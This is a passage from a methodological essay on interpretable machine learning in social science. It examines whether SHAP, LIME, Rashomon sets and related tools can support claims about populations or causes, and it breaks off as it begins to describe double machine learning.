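Liu and Yu (2026), in *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning*, make the best case for this kind of research. Like Watts, they hold that a real causal relationship should help to predict new cases. Researchers in public administration mostly judge relationships by whether a regression coefficient is statistically significant, and readers often suspect them of searching for significance. Accuracy on held-out data would give observational studies a check that takes less work than replication.

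Liu and Yu also want to reduce the number of competing explanations. Scholars have proposed dozens of reasons why policies spread from one government to another, and officials would like to know which few matter most. Researchers could train a separate model on each theory's variables and compare the models' accuracy, as a study of civil wars has done, or put all the variables into one model and rank them. They can also use flexible models to find thresholds and interactions that few scholars would think to propose, including patterns specific to a single government department. Agencies could adapt the models for practical tasks, such as finding households at risk of poverty.

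They advise researchers to choose features on theoretical grounds, and say that accurate prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a causal claim. Held-out accuracy tests a model's predictions, not the explanation a researcher attaches to them. In the invented example of pupils who care for sick relatives, the rule that long absence means a 26% risk of dropout would predict dropout well among new pupils, even though most of the gap came from caring. Comparing whole theories by their accuracy avoids some of this difficulty because it does not depend on any attribution.

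Researchers can easily slip from describing predictors to claiming causes. In their survey of earlier studies, most of which used SHAP, Liu and Yu report that the share of non-local residents was among the most significant predictors of regional crime. This wording carefully describes a model. The share could predict crime because newcomers commit more crimes, because they settle in cheap areas that already had more crime, or because the police record more crime where they live. A few paragraphs later, Liu and Yu describe green space as one of the "significant features affecting running", which turns a predictor into a cause.

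In *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities*, Han (2026) predicted how far broadband subscription in each of 83,359 census tracts (small areas of the United States) fell short of the national median. The feature with the largest average SHAP value was a product of income and education that Han had constructed. When Han removed this and 13 similar products and retrained the model, it still explained 53% of the variance, but income and the share of people without a high school diploma now had the largest values. Because the two versions were equally accurate, accuracy gave no reason to prefer one ranking over the other.

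Han calls the results predictive associations and notes that there is no unique way to divide credit among correlated features. Living in a rural area may be a proxy for difficult terrain, high costs or a lack of competing providers, and the model cannot separate these possibilities. Han therefore recommends pilot programmes before anyone treats these factors as causes.

### Checking attributions against a known truth

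*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined how often business researchers draw conclusions about the world from SHAP or LIME. The team found more than 700 papers that cited either method and went through them until they had 150 that used one to explain a model. In 63 of these (42%), the researchers drew inferences about the data from the explanations. Another 15% used ambiguous language.

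Most of the inferences were about the direction of a feature's effect, the relative importance of features, or which few features mattered most. One paper claimed to show which smartphone features customers prefer. Another recommended machine learning with SHAP as an "alternative to OLS" (ordinary linear regression).

The 42% is only a rough guide to the wider literature, because the 150 papers were not a random sample and sorting them required judgement about wording. But journals that Ragodos and colleagues count as top journals published 76% of the papers that drew such inferences, close to their 73% share of all 150 papers, so the practice is not confined to minor journals.

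To test whether such inferences would be correct, Ragodos and colleagues needed data with a known pattern. They simulated 5,000 loan applicants with ten features. A weighted sum of the features, plus some random noise, determined whether each applicant got a loan. With all features on a common scale, credit score had a weight of 5, income 3, having a cosigner 0.25, being married 0.1 and sex 0. They trained a neural network on 80% of the applicants, and it classified 86% of the others correctly. They then applied three tests to the explanations for 100 applicants:

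- **Sign:** for what share of applicants does a feature's attribution have the same sign as its true effect?
- **Ranking:** how closely does the order of the features by attribution match their order by true effect?
- **Most important features:** how many of the features with the largest attributions are also among those with the largest true effects?

SHAP did no better than random numbers on the sign and ranking tests. LIME did better than SHAP on all three tests, but not well. Ragodos and colleagues then simulated 100 more data sets with between 3 and 100 features. Conditions were close to ideal, since the features were independent and a linear rule without noise determined every outcome. Even so, with more than 20 features, SHAP generally got the sign right less than half the time, and LIME about half the time.

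### One person's value and the average effect

SHAP fails largely because a Shapley value compares a person with the average, as in the earnings example. Its sign therefore flips for everyone below the average, even when the effect is the same for all.

Ragodos and colleagues describe a simulated applicant, John, who has no late payments in the past two years, while the average applicant has about 12. Late payments reduce the chance of a loan, but John's Shapley value for them is large and positive. This is correct for John, because having fewer late payments than average helps him, but the sign test counts it as an error.

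John is married, and marriage slightly improves the chance of a loan, but his Shapley value for marriage is negative. His distance from the average cannot explain this, because being married puts him above it. The network has probably learned the wrong sign for marriage, perhaps because married applicants more often have a cosigner, which also improves the chance of a loan.

For any feature spread evenly around its average, half of the people fall below that average. A perfect linear model with exact Shapley values would therefore score about 50% on the sign test, so SHAP's scores in the 100 extra data sets are weak evidence of whether the networks had learned the right pattern. This argument does not explain LIME's scores, because LIME estimates slopes, but some of those networks may have had too little data. A data set could have as few as 100 rows, and almost as many features as rows.

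The sign test refutes one reading of SHAP that Ragodos and colleagues found among researchers. One paper in their review states that positive SHAP values indicate a "facilitative effect" on the outcome and that negative values indicate a suppressive one.

Many researchers use SHAP in ways that the three tests don't cover. Some plot everyone's Shapley values against the feature, which for a linear model gives a line that slopes in the right direction. Others average the absolute values, which loses the direction and gives more weight to features on which people differ widely. The ranking test also compares two different quantities, because the true effect of some features includes their effects through other features. Credit inquiries, for example, also lower an applicant's credit score, and a model that includes the score may attribute that part of the effect to the score.

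### Correcting the values

Ragodos and colleagues propose dividing each Shapley value by the person's distance from the average for that feature. For a linear model, this recovers the coefficient. In the loan data, the average correlation between the estimated and true rankings rose from near 0 to about 0.6. The estimated signs became much more accurate for features related to credit score, but less accurate for marriage and having a cosigner.

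The corrected values give a fairer test of whether attributions reveal the true pattern. Ragodos and colleagues compared three networks with AUCs of 0.60, 0.93 and 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen approved applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one. The explanations improved as the AUC rose, but even at 0.99 neither SHAP nor LIME got all the signs right. Making the features independent helped, but when marriage affected the chance of having a cosigner, both methods almost never found the correct sign for marriage.

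These errors are more worrying than the raw SHAP scores, because they show that a very accurate model can mislead about the direction of an effect even when the true relationship is a simple weighted sum. Most of the errors involved weak effects, though. With independent features and an accurate network, LIME got the sign right for every applicant on the stronger features and made mistakes on weak ones such as marriage. A network loses almost no accuracy by getting such a feature wrong. The errors still matter to social scientists, who often study small effects.

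For someone close to the average, the correction divides by a number near zero, which magnifies any error. The result of Bilodeau and colleagues also still applies. If the model is curved, the corrected value may not show whether the prediction rises or falls near the person's own value. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a card to SHAP results to help users judge whether their intuitive reading is justified for the model at hand.

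Zha and Chang used a different correction. They centred each feature, multiplied it by its Shapley value for each video and combined the products into what they call "regression-style coefficients". For a linear model, these coefficients have the right sign, but their size also depends on how much the feature varies across videos, so they are not comparable to ordinary regression coefficients.

Ragodos and colleagues tried other remedies too. Averaging 100 runs of LIME improved its scores on all three tests. Using a network with two hidden units instead of 100 barely changed the AUC but made some explanations more accurate. Averaging explanations across ten networks helped LIME but made no significant difference to SHAP.

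They then tested their recommendations on real home loan applications. Nobody knows the true effects in these data, so they used the coefficients of a published logistic regression as the standard. By that standard, the corrected SHAP values had the right sign significantly more often for ten of the twelve features. The improvement therefore shows closer agreement with a regression, which could itself be wrong, as in Verhagen's example of grandchildren and worry about climate change.

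Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use attributions to propose hypotheses and then test them by other means. They point to a study that used SHAP to find features associated with restaurant survival and then estimated the effects of those features with a causal inference method.

### A reliable model and a faithful explanation

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that better models and better explanation methods will not remove the problem. Tests of reliability and faithfulness do not show whether the model works the same way as the phenomenon.

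Oh and Jin address claims about structure, meaning how a phenomenon is organised causally, what mechanism produces it, or what would have happened under other conditions. They do not deny that a model can capture predictive patterns, and under some conditions researchers can use its behaviour to estimate an association in a population. They argue through three cases, in each of which the model agrees with the phenomenon more widely than in the one before.

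Neural networks trained to detect a viral lung infection from chest X-rays did well on held-out images, but an explanation method showed that they relied partly on the markers that distinguish left from right. This explanation was faithful, because swapping the markers between infected and healthy images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers predicted infection only because the infected and healthy images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

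New data exposed that mistake, but sometimes a misleading feature predicts well everywhere researchers can test. Oh and Jin give the example of how patients are positioned for an X-ray. A similar problem could arise with school dropout. Suppose that, in every school with records, the pupils who miss many days are exactly those who have lost touch with their classmates. A model that uses absence would make the same predictions as one that uses isolation, so no accuracy test on these schools could distinguish them, however many pupils it included.

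The researcher could distinguish the two models by looking at a pupil who missed many days but kept her friends. If the records contain no such pupil, the researcher has to look for a situation that produces one, such as a long bus strike. To recognise that the strike is useful, she needs to know something about absence and friendship that she can't learn from the model or its explanation.

Oh and Jin argue that even if a model is right about every possible input and uses no misleading features, its internal structure may differ from that of the phenomenon. Suppose pupils who miss lessons fail courses, and failing courses leads them to drop out. A table could list the correct risk of dropping out for every possible pupil without representing any of these steps. A faithful explanation of the table would then leave out the process that leads pupils to drop out.

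Another perfect model might happen to follow the same steps as the pupils. A researcher who believed its explanation would be right about the mechanism, but she would have had the same evidence of reliability and faithfulness for the table. Oh and Jin conclude that her belief would be true by luck, and that a belief true by this kind of luck is not knowledge.

They also consider models with causal assumptions built in. A researcher could force a model to predict failed courses from missed lessons, and dropout from failed courses. A faithful explanation would then describe these steps, but only because the researcher put them there. These assumptions would also leave open how the model computes each step, so the same question would arise again within each one.

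This argument is convincing about mechanisms but less so about causal effects. If a model correctly predicted what happened each time schools changed their attendance rules, that would support a causal claim even if the model worked nothing like the phenomenon. Oh and Jin can accept this, because they count interventions on the phenomenon as outside evidence. Held-out records usually contain no such interventions.

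Even if reliability and faithfulness cannot establish a finding about society, they can still be partial evidence for one. Each new population in which a model succeeds rules out the misleading features that would have failed there. A model that has succeeded in 30 countries therefore deserves more confidence than one that has succeeded in a single school district, although some misleading features may hold in all 30.

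### Possible and actual explanations

Philosophers have proposed several ways to learn from models that nobody fully understands. Oh and Jin discuss Juan Durán's reliabilism, which holds that a good record of predictions can justify believing a model's output even if we don't know how the model produced it. They accept this for a forecast of which pupils will leave school, but not for an account of why those pupils leave.

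Sullivan emphasises the link between a model and its target, and denies that opacity is the main obstacle to understanding. Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin on a checkerboard represent people of two races. A coin moves to the nearest free square whenever more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board becomes segregated, even though the rule allows a coin to stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind.

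Schelling's model shows that segregation could result from individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. A how-actually explanation of why real cities are segregated would need evidence that people have such preferences and move because of them. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence link uncertainty. Years later, empirical studies provided limited support for preferences as an actual cause.

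Sullivan notes that people can learn from Schelling's segregation simulation without knowing whether it ran on a computer or a real checkerboard, and applies the same reasoning to neural networks. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because training a neural network does not produce a rule stated in words. Schelling chose the rule that moves the coins, so researchers knew which preferences to look for in real people. A social scientist who wants to test what a neural network has learned must first extract a pattern from it, which requires a faithful explanation.

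Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, adds the condition that information from a neural network should count as explanatory only if the network does not rely on spurious features, which predict well for the wrong reasons. There is still no settled theory of when networks rely on them, so researchers have to investigate each case. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, also asks under what conditions a neural network can give people explanatory understanding of the world.

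According to Oh and Jin, Carlos Zednik treats explanation methods as tools for exploration. Oh and Jin endorse a version of this view, in which a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest how a phenomenon might work. They count the suggestion as a serious hypothesis only if it fits prior theory, agrees with evidence from systems whose structure is known, or can be tested empirically. This is not a demanding standard, since most patterns researchers find in social data can be tested in some way.

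A how-possibly explanation is most informative when people doubted that the outcome was possible. Schelling's explanation was informative because it was far from obvious that mild preferences could divide a city. Few people would have doubted that useful information can attract viewers on TikTok. Zha and Chang's result is therefore more valuable as a hypothesis about what usually attracts viewers, which still needs to be tested.

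### Evidence from outside the model

Oh and Jin name several kinds of evidence that could support a claim about structure: independent theory, findings from similar systems that scientists already understand, earlier support for the proposed mechanism, and interventions on the phenomenon itself. They do not say how much evidence is enough. A researcher can begin by listing other explanations for the pattern and looking for evidence that would distinguish between them.

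One rival explanation for the TikTok study's result is that informational videos come from creators with more followers. Comparing informational and emotional videos by the same creator would largely remove this difference. Another explanation is that the platform recommends informational videos more often. Researchers could test this by showing people both kinds in random order, away from TikTok, and recording which ones they watch to the end. If viewers still preferred the informational videos, interviews could help establish whether they were looking for practical advice or found those videos better made.

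For broadband, Han proposes adding data on where providers offer service, which would help separate a lack of supply from other disadvantages of rural areas. Han also suggests comparing places just above and below a subsidy threshold. If subscription rises only where the subsidy is available, cost is probably one of the barriers.

*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) uses two explanation methods, SHAP and permutation importance, in an experimental study of games in which players decide how much to contribute to a common fund. It presents both as measures of a feature's importance to "our models' behavior". The attributions still describe models, but when experimenters set each game's rules and assign players to games at random, differences in outcomes between games cannot be due to players choosing the rules that suit them.

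## Estimating a social pattern from a model's behaviour

*Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure for estimating an association in a population from a model's behaviour. Oh and Jin accept this use of models. The procedure begins with a question about people and ends with an estimate and its uncertainty.

### Coefficients and network weights

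Their example uses records from Portuguese schools, with 32 attributes for each pupil. Laura, an imaginary researcher, wants to know how language skills relate to mathematical skills. She measures them by pupils' grades in Portuguese and mathematics, which run from 0 to 20, and fits a linear regression:

predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

A pupil with the average Portuguese grade of 12.55 has a predicted mathematics grade of 10.46. Each further point in Portuguese is associated with 0.77 more points in mathematics, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. Laura can read the slope as a statement about pupils because she built the equation so that the two variables stand for the two skills and the coefficient stands for the strength of their association. Her reading still depends on the relationship being close to a straight line, and Verhagen's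 example of grandchildren shows how badly assuming the wrong shape can mislead.

Laura then trains a neural network on all the available features. The mean squared error on test data falls from 16.0 to 8.9, which means the typical error falls from 4 grade points to about 3. The network uses more features and has a more flexible form, so the improvement alone does not show that the relationship between the two grades is curved.

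No part of the network can replace the 0.77. A large weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the other weights. Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on images, in which a single unit responded to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. They argue that a network represents the world only as a whole, through the relationship between its inputs and outputs. Laura therefore has to learn from the network's predictions for pupils rather than from its parts.

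People also study a model's outputs to audit it. An auditor is suspicious of the model and checks it against something she already has, such as a law or known facts. A scientist hopes to learn something new from the model, so she has to trust it to some extent. An auditor might enter a pupil with 400 absences in one school year to see how the model handles a typing error. The result could be useful to the school, but it would not help a scientist learn about pupils, because no such pupil exists. Freiesleben and colleagues think that much of the argument over explanation methods comes from confusing these two goals. They advise scientists to audit a model repeatedly, and improve it, before trying to learn from it.

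### Five steps from a question to an estimate

Laura first turns her question into an exact quantity, as Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart recommend for any estimand. She asks for the average mathematics grade among pupils with a given Portuguese grade g:

Q(g) = E[Y | P = g]

Y is the mathematics grade, P is the Portuguese grade, and E stands for the average over the population.

In the second step, the researcher checks that an ideal model could answer the question. An ideal model's predictions depend on how she scores errors. With squared errors, the best prediction for a pupil is the average outcome among all pupils with the same features. With absolute errors, it is the median. For a classifier scored only on how many labels it gets right, it is the most common category. A dropout model scored this way could be ideal and still not give anyone's risk of dropping out, since it outputs "stays"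 whether the risk is 2% or 40%.

Laura's network minimises squared error, so its ideal version is m(x) = E[Y | X = x], where X contains all the features. Her question mentions only one of them. She can remove the others by averaging the ideal predictions over pupils who share a Portuguese grade:

Q(g) = E[m(X) | P = g]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of the pupils with a 14 in Portuguese study hard, and that the ideal model predicts 14 in mathematics for them and 11 for the other 40%. The answer for g = 14 is then 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 11 = 12.8. To use the formula, Laura needs to know how the other features are distributed among pupils with each grade. An ordinary partial dependence curve instead uses their distribution among all pupils. If only 40% of all pupils study hard, it would give 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 11 = 12.2.

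The third step is to define a description of the actual network that would give the right answer if the network were ideal. Laura applies the same averaging to the network's predictions, which produces a conditional partial dependence curve. She wants to know what mathematics grade to expect from a pupil with a certain Portuguese grade, whatever the reason, so she needs the kind of mixing that was a fault in the earnings example, where the curve mixed schooling with experience. Freiesleben and colleagues also require that a small change in the model change the description only slightly, so that a nearly ideal network gives a nearly correct answer.

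Fourth, Laura estimates the curve from the records she has by averaging the network's predictions over the pupils with each Portuguese grade. Because few pupils have very low or very high grades, she adds six copies of the data with every Portuguese grade moved up or down by one, two or three points. Her justification is that pupils have good and bad days and teachers mark inconsistently. This assumes that a pupil with a 12 might have received a 9 or a 15 with nothing else about her changed, which is a strong assumption on a 20-point scale.

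The estimated curve suggests that mathematics grades depend strongly on Portuguese grades only when the Portuguese grade is between about 8 and 17. The regression could not have shown this, because its slope is the same everywhere. Before Laura reports that the association weakens at both ends, she has to work out how uncertain the curve is, which is the fifth step.

### Model error and estimation error

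Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two reasons why the curve may be wrong. Model error is the difference between the answers that the ideal model and Laura's network would give if she knew the whole population. Estimation error arises because she can average the network's predictions over only a limited number of pupils.

Laura can estimate the random part of each error by resampling. If she keeps the network fixed and recalculates the curve with different sets of pupils, the variation reflects estimation error. If she also retrains the network each time, the variation includes model error too. In the example, most of the uncertainty came from model error, so an interval based on a single fixed network would have been far too narrow.

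With both errors included, the 95% bands are narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and wide outside that range. Laura can be confident about the steep part of the curve, but she has too few pupils with grades below 8 to conclude that language skills stop mattering there.

The combined interval assumes that the learning algorithm is unbiased, meaning that if Laura could train networks on many fresh samples, their average would equal the ideal model. Nobody can test this assumption. Resampling shows how much the networks differ from one another but not whether they all err in the same direction. If every network flattened the curve at high grades, the interval could be narrow and wrong. The assumption also conflicts with predictive modelling as Shmueli describes it, which tolerates some bias. Freiesleben and colleagues add that resampling the same records may understate the variance.

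Laura could have averaged the recorded mathematics grades of pupils with each Portuguese grade instead of using a neural network. Freiesleben and colleagues say they chose a simple case for illustration. They recommend the procedure where features are easy to collect but outcomes are expensive to measure or lie in the future. For instance, an education ministry might have Portuguese grades for every pupil but mathematics test results for only a small sample. A model could then estimate results for untested pupils who are similar to those tested, though it would be much less dependable for pupils unlike any of them. Freiesleben and colleagues advise researchers to calculate a quantity without a model where that is more reliable.

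The procedure yields associations, and interpreting them as causal requires further assumptions. For associations, it avoids the difficulty Oh and Jin raise about mechanisms, because even a bare table of correct dropout risks would show how risk varies with absence.

### Confidence intervals for Shapley values

Many researchers want to read a ranking by average absolute Shapley values, such as Han's for broadband, as a fact about a population. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, provide confidence intervals for that reading. Their target is the marginal Shapley value φ(x) that a researcher would obtain from the ideal model for squared error, summarised over the population in one of two ways:

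mean absolute value = E|φ(X)|

mean squared value = E[φ(X)²]

If the earnings equation were the ideal model, the mean squared value would be 2² × 3² = 36 for schooling and 0.5² × 14² = 49 for experience. A researcher with only a fitted model might calculate its Shapley values, average them and attach an ordinary standard error. Whitehouse and colleagues show that this generally fails, because errors in the fitted model carry over into the average. The usual interval would be valid only if those errors shrank faster than 1/√n, where n is the sample size, and even the errors of a correctly specified regression don't shrink that fast.

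Whitehouse and colleagues add two corrections to the average. One offsets errors in the estimated Shapley values, and the other uses the gap between actual and predicted outcomes to offset errors in the model. The usual calculations fail for the mean absolute value because the absolute-value function has a sharp corner at zero, so they replace the function with a smooth curve that follows it more closely as the sample grows.

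The intervals are valid in large samples, under conditions that social data may not meet. The estimated model has to approach the ideal one quickly enough, and mixing one person's values on some features with another person's values on the rest must not produce impossible people. Data that include both gender and pregnancy break the second condition. If a feature is irrelevant, its estimated variance shrinks to zero and the standard argument for the interval no longer applies. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum variance, which keeps the interval valid but can make it wider than necessary.

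*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) derives intervals for the conditional version, which measures how much each feature helps someone guess the model's prediction. One simulation shows how far the two versions can differ. The model is 2x₁ + x₃, each feature has a variance of 1, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁ but plays no part in the model. Someone who learns only x₂ can account for 0.8² = 64% of the variance of 2x₁, or 2.56 out of 4, while someone who already knows x₁ gains nothing from x₂. Averaging over the orders in which the features are learned gives a conditional importance of 1.28 for x₂ and 2.72 for x₁. The marginal values are 0 for x₂ and 4 for x₁.

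In 60 runs of 500 observations each, the conditional method found x₂ significant every time, while the marginal method did so in 5% of runs. Both results are correct, so a researcher who reports that a feature is "significant" has to say whether the test was conditional or marginal.

Gnasso's intervals also became too narrow when features were strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the 95% intervals for the two correlated features contained the true value only 73% and 68% of the time, and larger samples did not help. In such cases, Gnasso recommends reporting a single importance for the whole group of correlated features or estimating the variance by resampling.

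Other tools produce intervals that are easy to mistake for statements about society. *φ-Table* (2025) turns SHAP results into something like a regression table, with coefficients, standard errors and p-values, but these describe how the fitted model responds to its features. A small p-value means that the model responds clearly to a feature, which could be true even of a model that predicts badly. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents an R package for feature importance, warns that simple intervals from repeated training runs are not valid for inference, because the runs share many cases and their results therefore look more consistent than they should. Correcting for this overlap gives much wider intervals, although their coverage is still imperfect. For tree models, *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) tests robustness by adding a few imaginary cases to the ends of the branches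 and calculating how much the SHAP values could change.

### Models that predict alike but disagree

Retraining one algorithm may not reveal all the uncertainty about the model, because the algorithm may tend to produce the same kind of solution each time. When two features a and b are identical, as with days absent and lessons missed, many formulas make the same predictions, such as 2a, a + b, 2b and 3a − b. The table shows the results of two methods for each formula when both features have a variance of 1 and the pupil is one unit above average on both.

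| Formula | Marginal Shapley values for a and b | Permutation importance of a and b |
|---|---|---|
| 2a | 2 and 0 | 8 and 0 |
| a + b | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| 2b | 0 and 2 | 0 and 8 |
| 3a − b | 3 and −1 | 18 and 2 |

Every entry correctly describes its formula. Data on more pupils of the same kind would not help to choose between the formulas, since all four would fit the data equally well. Conditional Shapley values are 1 and 1 in every row, whichever feature matters.

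Even without identical features, researchers usually face what Rudin calls a Rashomon set of almost equally accurate models. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose studying the whole set. They choose a class of models F, a reference model and a tolerance ε, and define the set as

R(ε) = {f in F : error(f) ≤ error(reference) + ε}

The name comes from a 1950 film by Akira Kurosawa in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. For each model in the set, they measure how much it relies on a feature:

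reliance = error with the feature shuffled ÷ error with the feature intact

A reliance of 1 means that shuffling the feature's values leaves the model's error unchanged, and 2 means that it doubles the error. The range runs from the lowest to the highest reliance among the good models in the class. If the lowest value is well above 1, every good model relies on the feature. If the highest is close to 1, none relies on it much. A range from 1 to 5 means that some good models rely on it heavily and others do not rely on it at all.

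Correlated features tend to produce wide ranges of importance. Fisher and colleagues give the example of predicting promotion from age and accumulated wealth, where a model may do well by relying on either. A researcher can use conditional importance to find out what wealth adds, or shuffle both features together. In the table above, an accurate model can omit either a or b but not both, so the pair has a clear importance that neither feature has by itself.

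The range depends on F, the set of models the researcher allows. If F includes formulas such as 10a − 8b, reliance on a has no upper limit. A larger tolerance ε also widens the range, so the researcher should choose F and ε before seeing the results. To draw conclusions about the world from the range, she must assume that some model in the set relies on the feature as much as the real pattern does.

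Fisher and colleagues tested this reading in simulations where linear models had to approximate a curved relationship. Their intervals were two to four times as wide as ordinary resampling intervals. Under moderate curvature, they contained the true value as often as they should, while the ordinary intervals had begun to miss it too often. Under stronger curvature, both kinds missed it too often, and larger samples generally made this worse by narrowing the intervals around a wrong value.

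They also applied the method to COMPAS, whose formula they could not inspect. Using records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, they looked for models that predicted the COMPAS score for violent reoffending and measured how much such models could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion is more cautious than that of ProPublica's single regression because it does not assume that COMPAS has a particular form, though it does assume that at least one model in the set relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

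Later work shows that a single best model can be misleading. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the importance ranking from the best small decision tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 near-best trees. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Agreement was 0.71 on a diabetes data set but −0.22 on one called "bank". With the best 100 trees instead of one, these figures rose to 0.89 and 0.64. A researcher may therefore learn a good deal from a hundred near-best trees without finding them all.

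A feature's importance can also depend on the type of model. In *CASHomon Sets* (2026), the importance of two features about prior offences ranged from the lowest possible score to the highest among near-best decision trees. For one of these features, most trees gave a score close to one extreme or the other, while a set that mixed several types of model gave mostly middling scores. Comparing only the averages would have shown no disagreement.

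Finding these alternatives used to take so much computation that researchers had a practical excuse for ignoring them. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, recover almost all the near-best small trees with a tiny fraction of the time and memory of earlier methods. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) describes a dashboard that shows one model's top three features beside those that most of the near-best models rely on. For sparse regressions, *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) plots each feature's lowest and highest importance across the near-best models. All the models in such sets may still lack an important variable, a problem that *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) addresses.

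### When explanation methods disagree

Two explanation methods can also give conflicting results for the same model. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of data scientists said they had encountered this in their daily work. Sarpong and Commey cite tests of six methods in which the median correlation between rankings was below 0.5, even for methods that people treat as interchangeable.

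Many of the disagreements behind such figures, like the one over x₂, are not errors. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between methods is informative only if both compute the same quantity. They advise researchers to check first that the methods explain the same output and divide the features in the same way, and then to compare how each treats unknown features. The first checks would fail if, for example, one analyst explained a predicted probability and another its log odds, or if one treated a pupil's school as a single feature and another as 50 yes-or-no columns.

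If the methods do have the same target, their disagreement can show where to look more closely. *XALIGN* (2026) lists several possible causes, including interactions, sharp bends in the model and regions with little data. The researcher can test these by changing the inputs and observing how the output changes, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. *XALIGN* also treats agreement between methods as a sign of robustness. That is reasonable for claims about the model, but all the methods describe the same model, so their agreement adds no evidence that the model is right about people.

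### Recoding age and race

Before training a model, researchers make many small decisions about how to code the data, such as whether to record age in years or in bands and whether to combine racial categories that have few members. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found that such decisions can change SHAP results considerably. They used American census survey data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance.

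For one person in the income data, age had the largest attribution, 0.99. Hwang and colleagues then grouped age into 12 bands of equal width and replaced each person's age with the median of their band. The attribution fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place, although the model and the SHAP software stayed the same. In other experiments, they retrained the model after recoding, and age moved by up to 20 places in the ranking for some people. In the insurance data, putting White and Black people in the same category reduced the importance of race almost to zero.

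In the earnings example, suppose an analyst replaces schooling with two bands, coded as 9 years for everyone below 12 and 15 years for everyone else. If half the workers fall into each band, the average is still 12. A worker with 11 years of schooling is now coded as 9, so the same formula gives a Shapley value of 2 × (9 − 12) = −6 instead of 2 × (11 − 12) = −2.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, repeated the test with a fixed model of income and 120 people, grouping age in six different ways. Patel also reran each explanation method on unchanged data to measure how much its results varied by chance. The SHAP values for age changed by more than chance variation in all six groupings, with a median change between 2.4 and 59 times that variation. LIME's coefficients changed by more than chance variation in only two groupings, partly because LIME varied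 more from run to run. The predicted category changed for at most 5.8% of people, so similar predictions did not guarantee similar attributions.

The rankings barely moved, however. In every coding, the median rank correlation between the old and new order of features was above 0.97, and the same three features usually stayed on top. Hwang and colleagues, who reported shifts of 20 places, counted differently. Their income data had only eight features, so a shift that large was possible only because they had split categories such as occupation into many yes-or-no columns. They also reported extreme cases, from experiments in which the model itself had changed. Patel kept each category whole and reported medians. The results suggest that a ranking of whole features may be much more stable under recoding than the attribution for one person.

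Hwang and colleagues worry that a company could use recoding to hide discrimination. A social scientist might unintentionally do something similar by trying several codings and keeping the one with the clearest result. Some recodings also change the question, because the importance of being White or not is a different quantity from the importance of race in four categories. The definition of the estimand should therefore specify the coding.

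### A checking routine

A researcher who wants to report a pattern from a model can work through these checks:

1. **Fix the question.** Write down the quantity, the population and the coding of each feature before computing any explanation. Make sure that an ideal model trained with the chosen measure of error could answer the question.
2. **Check the model and the data behind each result.** Compare the held-out error with that of a simple baseline. Show how many cases lie behind each part of a curve, and do not interpret the parts with very few.
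3. **Rerun the explanation.** Apply it to the same model several times with different random seeds. Ignore differences no larger than the variation between runs.
4. **Retrain on resampled data.** Report how much the result varies, and say whether the interval covers model error, estimation error or both.
5. **Look for rival models.** Choose a tolerance in advance, include more than one type of model, and report the range of results among those that qualify.
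6. **Group features that can replace one another.** For correlations of about 0.9 or more, report the importance of the group.
7. **Try other defensible codings.** Use different age bands or categories, and report any that change the conclusion.
8. **Use a second method with the same target.** If the two disagree, change the inputs directly to find out what the model does.

A researcher's claim should be only as specific as her results allow. Suppose several models predict school dropout equally well, but some rely on days absent and others on lessons missed. If accuracy falls sharply in every model when she shuffles both measures together, she can report that attendance helps to predict dropout, but not which measure matters more. If predicted risk rises with family income in some of these models and falls in others, she can't report the direction of that association, even if each model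 gives a narrow interval.

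## Supporting a causal claim

A pattern that passes all of these checks is still an association. But if a researcher has an experiment, or defensible assumptions under which pupils are comparable, a black-box model can help her estimate a causal effect. She doesn't need to interpret the model, because she uses only its predictions.

### Double machine learning

Chernozhukov and colleagues set out the best-known way of doing this in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016). In a simple version, the researcher assumes that

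Y = θD + g(X) + error

Y is the outcome, such as dropout, D is the suspected cause, such as long absence, and X contains the other features she has to take into account. The estimand is θ, the effect of D on Y. The function g can have almost any shape, and she has no interest in it for its own sake. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, call such a function a nuisance function. The researcher takes five steps:

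1. Divide the pupils at random into, say, five folds.
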